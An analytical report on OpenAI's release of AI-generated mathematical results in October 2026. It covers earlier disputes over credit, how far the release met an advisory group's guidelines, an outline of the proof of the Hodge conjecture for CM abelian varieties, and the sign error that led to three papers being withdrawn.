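The claim that the model needed no mathematical help from staff is believable for most of the October results. The main evidence is OpenAI's own description of its procedure, since most of the prompts are unpublished and a Lean proof doesn't show who thought of the argument. But the scale of the release also supports the claim. OpenAI's mathematicians could not have supplied the key ideas for 372 problems in a few weeks, just as they could not have refereed 722 manuscripts. "Without human ideas" can only mean without new ideas from the people running the model, because the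 proofs build on theorems that mathematicians had already published.

That argument from scale doesn't work for a single paper. One mathematician could easily have spent a week helping with the CM proof, which OpenAI treats as an exception to its standard procedure. This doesn't show that anyone did help, since using a larger team of agents would also be an exception. But the CM paper is a poor example for arguing that one prompt is enough.

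People at OpenAI decided to publish the proofs with a warning instead of waiting for them to be fully checked. Lean had not fully checked them and, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, neither had a specialist. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote the next day that apparently "no human has understood just about any of these proofs yet". If that was also true inside OpenAI, the staff who approved the Hodge papers were relying on the model's record on other problems and on whatever checks it had run on its own work.

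## How OpenAI announced the results

OpenAI announced the October results in a post of about 350 words that named no theorems and did not mention the Hodge conjecture. A month earlier, it had presented the Navier–Stokes proof at a press briefing. By October it had reason to be more cautious, because three of its earlier announcements about mathematics had ended in public disputes.

### Earlier announcements that went wrong

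In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote on X that GPT‑5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder reported. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT‑5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't solved any of the problems itself. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

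The ten results of August 2026 were new theorems, but this time OpenAI understated how much progress others had made. It first claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later corrected the wording. One proof concerns how tightly balls fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American, it depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI presented as its own. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible" more than OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would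 make small updates to the paper.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes broke out the night before OpenAI's 8 September announcement. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a breakdown in the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then used their method on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck denied this at the press briefing, saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." He added that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers the briefing.

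The Navier–Stokes proof did resemble the pair's approach, according to the same article, but Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the approaches "appear to be different". Even if the approaches are similar, that is weak evidence of copying, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had originally developed the technique, and anyone who had read their work could have tried it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

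In all three disputes, critics objected to OpenAI's claims about novelty and credit, and their case did not depend on a proof being false. The disputes gave OpenAI reason to tone down its publicity and cite other people's work more carefully, but neither precaution would have caught the sign error in the Hodge papers.

### What people expected in September

Within three days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI confirmed to the New York Times that it had made substantial progress on another Millennium problem. AI寒武纪, writing on the Chinese news site ifeng, identified the problem as the Hodge conjecture without naming a source, and said OpenAI was still considering how to publish the results prudently. AI寒武纪 also repeated a rumour that Anthropic was close to solving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium problem about elliptic curves, and speculated that three Millennium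 problems might be solved within a month.

On 17 September, The Information published Palazzolo's report *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* and listed the Hodge conjecture among its topics. "Close to solving" is a much stronger claim than the earlier "substantial progress". A mathematician who proves the conjecture for a new class of varieties has made substantial progress, but may have no idea how to prove the remaining cases.

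The rumour of a counterexample, which opens Cao's essay on André Weil, was a sensible guess. A single Hodge class that comes from no algebraic cycle would refute the conjecture, whereas a proof has to cover every smooth projective variety. OpenAI had also just settled Navier–Stokes in the negative. But confirming a counterexample requires ruling out every possible cycle, which Weil had tried and failed to do. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, by Leech and colleagues' count.

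OpenAI published neither a full proof nor a counterexample. According to a summary in the New York Times report on the release, which Singapore's Straits Times reprinted as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the results solve no Millennium Prize problem. The CM theorem justifies the words "substantial progress", but it doesn't bring the whole conjecture close to being settled, because most varieties are not abelian and most abelian varieties don't have CM.

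It is unclear which result OpenAI had in mind when it spoke to the newspaper. It may already have had a version of the CM proof. It may also have had in mind the eightfolds paper, which is dated 18 September, one day after The Information's report, and was the first in the chain of three that OpenAI later withdrew. Anyone who believed that paper's argument in mid-September could reasonably have hoped to extend it to many more varieties. If OpenAI's optimism came from that paper, the September reports were partly based on a proof with a sign error. This is speculation, but it would explain why the published results fell so far short of "close to solving".

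### The advisory group

OpenAI first described the wider results on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It said that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians, who had begun to discuss how best to inform the field. The only Millennium problem OpenAI named in the opening paragraph was Navier–Stokes.

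The post also introduced a group of nine mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. The group's immediate task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results.

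Many mathematicians were suspicious of the arrangement, and Hairer (2026) responded the next day in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He wrote that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement in which 25 Fields medallists criticised the labs' pursuit of famous problems. He also wrote that the members receive no money, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they had signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

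One member of the group, François Charles, is known for work on the Tate conjecture for K3 surfaces, which is close to the subject of two of the withdrawn papers. The group had agreed to advise on how to release the results, not to referee the manuscripts, so its involvement is not evidence that Charles or any other member had read the Hodge papers beforehand.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Eight days after AGMAI was announced, it published its recommendations for any AI company in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The recommendations depend on whether a human understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands it yet, the company should meet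 a longer list of conditions when it publishes the work, and then help pay for people to understand it.

OpenAI named no responsible mathematician for any of the October manuscripts, so the longer list is the one to judge it by.

### The post and the repository

OpenAI published the results one week later, on 6 October. In the post, it described them only as "a broad range of new mathematical results" and didn't say how many papers there were. It said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, with details to follow.

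That number, 722, is in the repository on GitHub, a website used mostly to share code. One file lists the 372 result families by field, and another records later changes. Each manuscript has its own folder, named after its title and date. The Lean code is in a separate part of the repository.

OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions of the papers public. Constantin reported that it also gave each paper its own citation block, a short text for other authors to copy into their references. The warning about results without a Lean proof is in the README, the repository's front page.

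The Hodge papers had no special place in this collection. Their family, number 032, comes well after the zeta theorem and Hilbert's tenth problem. OpenAI singled out the CM result in the README, but only as an exception to its standard procedure. Constantin describes the result as a proof of the Hodge conjecture "for CM abelian varieties". Without that restriction, the description would be a claim to the Millennium Prize.

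The titles of the three withdrawn papers were also restrained. Each specifies the varieties it is about, and two don't contain the name Hodge. Despite the rumours, no paper in the repository was titled as a solution to the Millennium problem. In these titles, OpenAI avoided the mistake it had made with the Erdős problems, where a loose use of "unsolved" had caused all the trouble.

OpenAI withdrew the three papers, which made up most of its published work on the Hodge conjecture, the next day. It recorded the withdrawal in the repository's history file, as Retraction Watch reported. The brief announcement post had not mentioned the Hodge work, so OpenAI had nothing to correct there, and people who read only the post would not have learned about the work or the withdrawal.

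### The request to stop

In its first recommendation, AGMAI had asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI did not follow this recommendation, arguing in the post that "it is important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics" so that it could develop better tools for scientists and eventually release the model.

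The dates on the manuscripts suggest that work continued after AGMAI's request of 29 September. Two of the withdrawn Hodge papers reportedly have later dates, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated 6 October, the day of the release. These dates may only record the final write-up, but OpenAI's count of results also grew, from more than 100 resolved problems on 21 September to about 234 classified as fully solved by 6 October.

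The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) said that OpenAI had ignored "the central premise" of AGMAI's position. This is an overstatement. AGMAI made clear that it did not endorse the testing, but it assumed in the rest of its recommendations that the testing would continue, and its first principle was that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI refused AGMAI's request but accepted some of the conditions AGMAI had set for companies that refused.

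### The other recommendations, point by point

AGMAI wanted companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even where a model had found the ideas independently. It also wanted them to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terminology. AGMAI said companies should do this themselves before release and not leave it to mathematicians. OpenAI promised improvements only for future releases.

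Mathematicians have since started to revise the papers instead. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that OpenAI's papers "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They set up a second repository for improved versions and invited everyone from students to professors to contribute.

OpenAI may have had too little time for all of this, since AGMAI had published its advice only a week before and had also asked for speed. But the model could have done much of the work in parallel. At Leech and colleagues' upper estimate of $1,000 per result, spending the same amount again to revise all 372 would have cost $372,000, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof. The revised papers might still have been poor, but AGMAI asked only that companies do the best their models could manage.

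AGMAI recommended a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, where each paper has a permanent identifier and every change is recorded. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, which records changes, and promptly recorded the Hodge withdrawals there. But the owner of a GitHub repository can delete files or rewrite their history, so readers depend on OpenAI to keep its promise about earlier versions. OpenAI said it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative that met the guidelines.

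In the same point, AGMAI urged companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI's post is more modest than its August publicity, though it ends with the company's plans to release the model.

AGMAI asked for several details about every result, including a summary of the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works.

| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI provided |
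|---|---|
| The name of the model | A description, "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | Prompts for ten results |
| A chain of thought, possibly summarised | Summaries for ten results |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates of computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |

Ten results are less than 3% of the total. OpenAI nominally followed this recommendation by publishing something under most of the headings, but AGMAI had asked for the details "for each result released". The effort of publishing the rest hardly excuses the omission, because the company must have had the prompts to run the model.

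OpenAI came closer to following AGMAI's recommendations on Lean proofs. AGMAI wanted companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and, where full formalisation would take too long, to state clearly how much of a paper they had formalised. OpenAI published many Lean proofs, promised more, and warned readers about the proofs it had not formalised. The three withdrawn Hodge papers must have contained such proofs.

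AGMAI also asked for a "challenge file" with each formal proof. This file states the theorem separately, so that a program can confirm that the code proves exactly that statement. A mathematician then only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

**Problem selection and failures.** AGMAI asked companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to say how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the total of about 4,000, which is more than companies usually disclose about failed attempts. The total is less useful for judging a particular result, because a model that solves 9% of a mixed list might solve half of the easier problems and almost none of the hardest.

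For the CM paper, the relevant failures would include the attempt on the full Hodge conjecture that OpenAI's agents began on 1 September. Readers would want to know how long the agents worked on it, and whether they tried other classes of abelian varieties before they succeeded with CM. AGMAI also wanted companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem they solved. For a famous conjecture with many special cases, this would show whether a person had chosen the case that was solved.

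OpenAI's promise of workshops and conferences broadly meets AGMAI's request for money to help people understand the results. But AGMAI had set the condition that existing nonprofit institutions decide which projects to fund, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI itself would direct how mathematicians study the results. OpenAI did not say in the post how much it would spend or who would decide.

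### AGMAI's response

AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin. That follows from its recommendations, which treat publication as the first step and human understanding as the goal. Constantin also quotes AGMAI's warning that research on proprietary models could lead to a "two-tier system" in which the labs pull ahead of all other mathematicians.

The Hodge papers are an example of the imbalance. From 6 October, geometers could read the CM proof, but they could not use the model that wrote it to explain an obscure step or to try the same method on another class of varieties. They could use public models, which OpenAI had described as significantly less capable.

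OpenAI could fairly say that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, since it partly followed several of the group's recommendations. That doesn't mean that AGMAI approved the release. The group has no power to make decisions at any company, and it states on its website that companies remain responsible for their own decisions.

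## The proof for abelian varieties with complex multiplication

*The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties*, the Hodge paper that OpenAI left up, proves that on every complex abelian variety with CM, in any dimension, every Hodge class is a rational combination of classes of algebraic cycles. Xie (2026) outlines the argument in *What the Machine Invented*, as part of a survey of 38 of OpenAI's result families. The survey began with an AI reading of each manuscript, and a later review compared the theorem statements with the repository, so the outline explains the proof's strategy but does not verify the proof.

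### What the theorem covers

A product of abelian varieties with CM also has CM, so the theorem covers all their powers and products. Markman's theorem on fourfolds, combined with earlier reductions by Tankeev and by Moonen and Zarhin, had already settled the Hodge conjecture for every abelian variety of dimension five or less. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (Broe and Jiang, 2026) recounts these reductions. The new cases start in dimension six, where mathematicians had only partial results, such as Li's theorem on powers of CM fourfolds.

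Abelian varieties with CM are rare. Only countably many values of τ give an elliptic curve with CM. Abelian varieties of dimension g depend on g(g+1)/2 continuous parameters, but those with CM are still countable. They are also dense, so every abelian variety has CM varieties arbitrarily close to it.

That closeness doesn't extend the theorem to nearby abelian varieties without CM. Deligne proved that Hodge classes on abelian varieties are absolutely Hodge by treating the CM case and then extending the property along families to all the others. Algebraic cycles are harder to extend this way. When the equations of a variety change slightly, a Hodge class can remain a Hodge class while the subvariety representing it disappears, and nobody has shown that some other cycle always replaces it. The variational Hodge conjecture states that one does. Together with the CM theorem, it would imply the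 Hodge conjecture for every abelian variety.

The theorem also does not cover K3 surfaces, even those whose Kuga–Satake abelian variety has CM. Applying the theorem to them first requires algebraic cycles that link the surface to the abelian variety. Floccari and Fu conjecture that such cycles exist for every projective hyper-Kähler variety, and one of the withdrawn papers was meant to provide them for K3 surfaces.

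### André's reduction to Weil classes

Finding the Hodge classes on a CM abelian variety is a counting problem. If the variety has dimension g, its complex cohomology of degree 1 has 2g dimensions, and the extra symmetries split it into 2g lines. Each line has type (1,0), marked plus, or type (0,1), marked minus. Products of 2p different lines span the cohomology of degree 2p. The Galois group, the group of symmetries of the number field behind the CM, permutes the lines. A choice of 2p lines contributes Hodge classes exactly when it has as many pluses as minuses and still does after every such permutation.

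On the surface E × E with τ = i, the four lines are dz and dw, marked plus, and their conjugates dz̄ and dw̄, marked minus. Of the six pairs, four contain one plus and one minus. The only non-trivial Galois symmetry swaps each line with its conjugate, so these pairs stay balanced. This gives four Hodge classes of degree 2, which matches the direct calculation with periods.

Yves André proved in 1992 that every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety comes from Weil classes. For each balanced choice of lines, he built a new abelian variety with one factor per line and a CM field acting on the whole. Because the choice is balanced, the Weil classes on the new variety are Hodge classes. Pulling these classes back along a map from the original variety to the new one gives the Hodge classes that came from those lines. The Weil classes André needed are all split, in the sense used in the title of OpenAI's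 eightfolds paper, although he had to allow fields larger than imaginary quadratic ones. A proof that every split Weil class is algebraic would therefore have proved the CM theorem.

OpenAI's paper contains its own reduction, which needs less than that. According to Xie, the paper presents it as an incremental step beyond the work of André and Milne, a 2003 result of Fumio Hazama, and a recent paper on periods.

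### Four rows of signs

The reduction is easiest to follow as a table in which each chosen line has a row listing its sign after each Galois permutation. Complex conjugation reverses every sign, so each conjugate pair of permutations needs only one column. A choice of lines is balanced if every column has as many pluses as minuses.

A CM field of degree six with cyclic Galois group contains an imaginary quadratic field. An abelian threefold B with CM by the sextic field and an elliptic curve with CM by the quadratic field can produce the four rows on the left.

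| Row | Original signs | After a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from B | + + − | + + + |
| 2, from B | + − + | + − − |
| 3, from B | − + + | − + + |
| 4, from the elliptic curve | − − − | − − − |

Every original column has two pluses and two minuses, so the rows give a Hodge class of type (2,2) on the product of B and the curve. Two rows with opposite signs throughout would give a class of type (1,1), which is the class of a divisor by Lefschetz's theorem. No two of the original rows are opposite, so products of divisors can't account for this class. It is a Weil class on a fourfold, so it is algebraic by Markman's theorem.

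A switch replaces two rows by two others with the same column sums. Here (+ + −) and (+ − +) become (+ + +) and (+ − −). The columns stay balanced, and the rows now form two opposite pairs, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. This works for a table of any length, because swapping two entries at a time can put a column in any order. A chain of switches therefore turns every balanced table into opposite pairs, which can be handled using divisors.

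Each switch has the form v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄, where each v is a row of signs. If algebraic cycles realise all such relations, joining the cycles along the chain gives a cycle for the original Hodge class. This doesn't simplify the example, because its single switch is the original relation rearranged. But for a relation with twenty or a hundred rows, it reduces the problem to relations that each involve at most four abelian varieties.

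Hazama had already shown that the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties follows from the case of classes of type (2,2). In *Hodge cycles and quadratic relations between holomorphic periods on CM abelian varieties*, Gao and Ullmo (2024) found an analogous result for periods, the numbers obtained by integrating forms such as dz over closed loops. For any simple CM abelian variety A, they construct another one, B, such that degree-two relations, which involve single products of periods, generate all the non-trivial Hodge relations between the holomorphic periods of A × B.

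The remaining step was to find the cycles. In September 2026, *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026) came close with a different method. It shows that every rational class of type (2,2) on a CM abelian variety comes from a certain analytic object, whose algebraic counterpart would be a cycle. According to the paper, the Hodge conjecture still requires passing from the analytic object to an algebraic one. OpenAI's manuscript, which followed a few weeks later, produces the cycles from surfaces and does not seem to fill that gap.

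### Where the cycles come from

Suppose that A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are the abelian varieties belonging to the four rows of a switch, and that a complex surface S has maps to all of them. Choose a column in which all four signs are plus. (If every column of v₁ and v₂ has opposite signs, the rows already pair off and there is nothing to prove; if the matching signs are minuses, conjugation turns them into pluses.) The column picks out a holomorphic one-form on each abelian variety, and these pull back to forms ω₁, …, ω₄ on S. If the integral

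∫ ω₁ ∧ ω₂ ∧ ω̄₃ ∧ ω̄₄

over S is not zero, then the image of S in the product of the four varieties is an algebraic cycle with a non-zero part where the required Hodge classes lie. Those classes form a space of dimension one over the CM field. The field acts through maps from the abelian varieties to themselves, so one non-zero algebraic class produces all the others.

The hard part is finding a surface with maps to four prescribed abelian varieties and a non-zero integral. OpenAI's proof uses compact ball quotients. Each is formed from the unit ball in two-dimensional complex space by identifying points related by a discrete group of symmetries. The group comes from a Hermitian form of signature (2,1) in three variables over a CM field.

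To obtain the maps, the manuscript works with the Albanese variety of such a surface, the abelian variety through which all its maps to abelian varieties pass. Arithmetic supplies extra operators on the Albanese variety, called Hecke operators. At suitable primes they satisfy a cubic equation,

Φ³ − D₁Φ² + qD₂Φ − q³D₃ = 0,

and the power of q that divides the relevant eigenvalue reveals whether the corresponding sign is a plus or a minus. A result from p-adic Hodge theory then turns this divisibility into information about Hodge type. In this way the proof finds maps to the prescribed CM abelian varieties and avoids Jonathan Rogawski's classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables.

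The manuscript builds its one-forms from theta series, which are infinite sums over lattices, and combines them into a form ξ of type (2,0) on the surface. If ξ is non-zero, the integral of ξ ∧ ξ̄ can't vanish, because the integrand has the same sign everywhere. This argument uses only one form, but a switch needs two different forms, one for v₁ and v₂ and the other for v₃ and v₄.

The proof keeps nearly all the ingredients of the theta series fixed and varies only a complex structure, at a place where the Hermitian form is definite. The integral stays non-zero throughout by continuity. Weak approximation, a theorem that allows real choices to be replaced with rational ones as close as desired, then gives an endpoint with rational coordinates and the other pattern of signs. Xie calls this step "fixed-input variation" and reports finding no precedent for it.

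The continuity argument only works for the integral near the point where the move begins, so an endpoint with the right signs has to lie close enough to that point. Xie singles out the continuity claim as a central step to check. The sign tables are elementary by comparison, and a specialist's time is better spent checking the surfaces.

The survey classifies the proof as a new combination of established tools. It says the theta-series part follows work by Stephen Kudla and John Millson, and later work by Millson with Nicolas Bergeron and Colette Moeglin, who had used theta series to prove cases of the Hodge conjecture on ball quotients themselves. The survey's list of results that the proof reuses does not include Markman's theorem or the work of Floccari and Fu. Li had relied on Markman's work for the CM fourfolds, so the two approaches appear to be separate. They agree in the dimensions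 where both apply.

### Independence from the withdrawn papers

The error in the three withdrawn papers does not affect the CM theorem. According to Xie, the CM paper does not cite the eightfolds paper. It also does not use homological mirror symmetry, on which the withdrawn arguments relied. Other papers in the family use the CM theorem as an input.

The proof has its own sign conventions, though, and Xie lists three places where they must be consistent, including the formula that determines a plus or minus sign from an eigenvalue. Reversing the signs in all four rows would matter little, because v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄ would still hold, but a mistake in only some of the rows would lead to the wrong abelian varieties.

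*The Tate conjecture for ordinary Calabi-Yau threefolds* (Brantner, 2026) dates the manuscript 6 October, the day of the release. The withdrawn papers have earlier dates, so if they use the CM theorem, the model must have had the theorem before it finished the manuscript.

Xie also calls the standard procedure, to which the CM proof was an exception, a fixed "computation procedure". That wording suggests the exception was more likely a different use of computing than help from a mathematician.

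### What follows over finite fields

The largest consequence concerns John Tate's conjecture about varieties over finite fields, where arithmetic is like arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime. Classes of type (p,p) are defined using complex numbers, which are not available here, so Tate's conjecture uses a different test from Hodge's. Over a field with q elements, the Frobenius map raises every coordinate to the power q, and it acts on a version of cohomology suited to these fields. Tate conjectured that the classes Frobenius leaves fixed, after a standard rescaling, are combinations of classes of algebraic cycles.

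The CM theorem implies the Tate conjecture for every abelian variety over a finite field. Milne (1999) recalls proving this implication in *The Tate Conjecture for Certain Abelian Varieties over Finite Fields*. The two are linked because every abelian variety over a large enough finite field, up to a change that doesn't affect the conjecture, comes from reducing the equations of a complex abelian variety with CM modulo a prime. Algebraic cycles on the complex variety reduce along with it.

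But the reduced variety can have more classes than the complex one. For example, the elliptic curve with τ = i, given by y² = x³ − x, gains maps to itself modulo 3 that have no complex counterpart. Its product with itself then has six independent divisor classes instead of four, so reducing the complex cycles would miss two. Milne showed that divisor classes on the reduced varieties, combined with reductions of Hodge classes from CM varieties, generate all the classes that Frobenius fixes. Tate had already proved the divisor case, so once the Hodge classes are known to be algebraic, every class that Frobenius fixes is algebraic too.

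Milne's work also yields the Hodge standard conjecture for abelian varieties in every characteristic. In this conjecture, Alexander Grothendieck predicted the sign of certain intersection numbers between algebraic cycles. Over the complex numbers it follows from Hodge theory, which isn't available over finite fields. Li credits the case of four-dimensional abelian varieties to Giuseppe Ancona.

Earlier in 2026, Matt Broe had used Markman's theorem to prove the Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields. In September Li extended this to all powers of abelian varieties of dimension at most four, in a 36-page paper that constructs many of the cycles from families of curves. Both results are now special cases of a theorem that holds in every dimension. They still have some value as independent confirmation in low dimensions, and Li's explicit cycles may be useful to people who want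 more than a proof that the cycles exist.

The CM theorem does not settle the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over larger fields, such as number fields or function fields of characteristic p. Broe and Jiang proved the remaining cases for fourfolds in November, using Markman's theorem.

### How mathematicians have checked and used it

The CM paper had no Lean proof when Xie recorded its status on 11 October, so a person or another model has to check its roughly 3,900 lines of source by reading them. Most of the release also lacked Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues counted them for 42% of results in October, and the Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean, reported them for about 45% of papers in November. The share was slightly higher among the famous results, where 19 of the 38 families had a formal proof of the main theorem under the survey's original labels.

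Length probably didn't stop OpenAI from formalising the proof, since the release includes an 867-file Lean proof of a theorem on how closely fractions can approximate π. Formalising the CM theorem would require coding the definitions in the Hodge conjecture itself, then ball quotients, Albanese varieties and the necessary parts of p-adic Hodge theory. The reduction to four rows would be much easier to formalise, but it is the part that least needs formal checking.

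Specialists have started to cite the result. Broe and Jiang write that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties "was proved", along with the Tate conjecture over finite fields. They cite a 2026 work whose label has no author's initials, which fits a paper signed by a company. Both work on this kind of problem, so their statement deserves more weight than a news report. But it is one sentence in a survey of earlier work, they don't say whether they checked the proof, and their own theorem doesn't depend on the result.

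Brantner is more reserved. In a note added to his paper, he writes that OpenAI "released a manuscript" on the subject after he had proved his results and that, as far as he knows, it doesn't overlap with them. He doesn't comment on whether the proof is right, and didn't need to, because his paper deals mainly with Calabi–Yau threefolds and with integral coefficients. Neither paper tests the CM theorem as a later proof that relied on it would.

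A clearer version of the manuscript would help, and the obvious place for one is the *oai-math-revised* project, which Nellore and colleagues launched in October. Its organisers publish revised write-ups on a public website and have asked for volunteer administrators and reviewers, sorted by the subject categories in OpenAI's own overview of the release. One of the four organisers, Johannes Schmitt, is an algebraic geometer. The announcement doesn't mention the CM paper or any other individual manuscript. A reviser of the CM paper could begin by collecting the sign conventions in one place and writing out the continuity argument in full.

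## The three withdrawn papers and their sign error

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew used homological mirror symmetry to look for algebraic cycles. All three failed at the same step because the model had misread a sign in a theorem from 2013. Lekili and Sheridan, of Imperial College London and the University of Edinburgh, explain the failure in their November note. They examined only this step, so the papers could contain other errors.

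### From algebraic cycles to Lagrangians

A symplectic manifold is a space of even dimension with a rule that assigns a signed area to every small two-dimensional piece. The simplest example is the plane with its ordinary area. A Lagrangian is a smaller space inside the manifold, with half its dimension, in which every small two-dimensional piece has area zero. Every smooth curve in the plane is Lagrangian, since a curve has no two-dimensional pieces. In higher dimensions the condition is much more restrictive.

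An immersion places one space smoothly inside another and allows the first space to cross itself, as a figure eight does in the plane. The withdrawn papers needed Lagrangian immersions of a space L into a symplectic manifold Y.

Maxim Kontsevich proposed in the 1990s that a complex variety X can have a symplectic partner Y, called its mirror, with

DᵇCoh(X) ≃ Fuk(Y).

Mathematicians build the left side from algebraic objects on X, such as subvarieties and vector bundles, and the right side, the Fukaya category of Y, from Lagrangians. The symbol between them means the two sides have the same structure, so a Lagrangian in Y corresponds to something algebraic on X. Lekili and Sheridan credit Mohammed Abouzaid and Paul Seidel with the key work on the cases that matter here. The withdrawn papers began with an argument that each X they covered has such a mirror.

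To use this for the Hodge conjecture, one starts with a Hodge class α on X, which corresponds to an n-dimensional homology class β in Y, where n is the complex dimension of X. If some Lagrangian in the class β belongs to the Fukaya category, the equivalence turns it into an algebraic object on X with class α, so α is a combination of classes of algebraic cycles.

Lekili and Sheridan accept this approach as valid. They trace it to a 2009 paper by Katzarkov and add that various mathematicians had tried it without success. The difficulty is that only some Lagrangians belong to the Fukaya category.

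### Discs and obstructions

The Lagrangians that belong to the Fukaya category are called unobstructed, and the figure eight shows how a Lagrangian can fail to be one of them. Each of its two lobes encloses a disc whose boundary runs along the curve and has one corner, at the crossing. The category's algebra depends on counting such discs, and it breaks down if the contributions of discs with a single corner don't cancel. Each disc of area A has weight T^A in the count, where T is a formal variable. The two lobes can therefore cancel only if their areas are equal, since T⁵ − T⁵ is zero but T⁵ − T³ is not.

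A Lagrangian may also become usable after a correction, called a bounding cochain and written b. It has to solve the equation

m₀ + m₁(b) + m₂(b, b) + … = 0,

where mₖ counts discs with k inputs along the boundary. If some b solves the equation, the Lagrangian is unobstructed.

Whether a crossing can cause trouble depends on its two integer degrees, one for passing from the first sheet of L to the second and one for passing back. The degrees add up to n, the dimension of L. For the figure eight, they are −1 and 2.

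The correction b has degree 1, and mₖ changes the total degree by 2 − k, so k inputs of degree 1 give an output of degree k + (2 − k) = 2. Every term in the equation therefore has degree 2, so a crossing can obstruct L only if one of its two degrees is 2.

If L has no such crossing, any obstruction must come from the ordinary topology of L. The withdrawn papers handled such obstructions by adapting a theorem of Fukaya, Oh, Ohta and Ono. It requires that independent homology classes of dimension n − 2 in L stay independent in Y, and that a certain count of spheres meeting L be zero. The second condition holds automatically for these mirrors. The remaining condition is that no crossing has degree 2. In the papers, making all the degrees odd was meant to ensure this.

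### The theorem from 2013

The papers used the Gromov–Lees h-principle to get a first immersion in the class β. An h-principle is a theorem that guarantees a geometric object exists whenever the obvious topological conditions hold. Geometers call such problems flexible, and call a problem rigid when topology alone doesn't settle it. The h-principle does not control how often the immersion crosses itself or in which degrees.

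For that, the model used a theorem about removing crossings. *Constructing exact Lagrangian immersions with few double points* (Ekholm, Eliashberg and colleagues, 2013) proved that one can deform a Lagrangian immersion until it has almost as few crossings as topology allows. The theorem gives an eight-dimensional torus in flat space with only two crossings, where geometers had expected at least 2⁷ = 128.

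When n is even and L is orientable, each crossing has a sign, +1 or −1, and the number I is the sum of the signs. A deformation can create or remove two crossings of opposite sign together, but it can't change I. An immersion with I = 3 therefore always has at least three crossings. Writing n = 2k, the theorem yields an immersion with

- |I| crossings if (−1)ᵏI is negative,
- |I| + 2 crossings if (−1)ᵏI is zero or positive.

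### Reading the sign the wrong way round

The sign of a crossing depends on the orientation of the surrounding space, and reversing the orientation changes every +1 to −1. The standard choice is the orientation that comes from the symplectic structure. Lekili and Sheridan write J for the count under that convention, and it satisfies

2J = β·β − (−1)ᵏχ(L),

where β·β is the number of times the class β meets itself and χ(L) is the Euler characteristic of L. Ekholm and colleagues used the opposite convention without mentioning it, so their I equals −J. The withdrawn papers took I to equal J.

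The mirror of an abelian eightfold has k = 4, and L has dimension eight. A crossing then adds −1 to J if its degrees are odd and +1 if they are even. If β·β = 0 and χ(L) = 6, then J = −3.

With I = J = −3, the number (−1)⁴I is negative and the theorem seems to guarantee three crossings. Three signs can add up to −3 only if all of them are −1, so all three crossings would be odd. None could have degree 2, and L would be unobstructed, as expected in the papers.

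But I is really +3, so the other case of the theorem applies and gives 3 + 2 = 5 crossings. Five signs add up to −3 only if four are −1 and one is +1, so four crossings are odd and one is even.

| J, for k = 4 | Crossings if I were equal to J | Crossings with I = −J |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 odd | 4 odd, 1 even |
| 0 | 1 odd, 1 even | 1 odd, 1 even |
| 3 | 1 odd, 4 even | 3 even |

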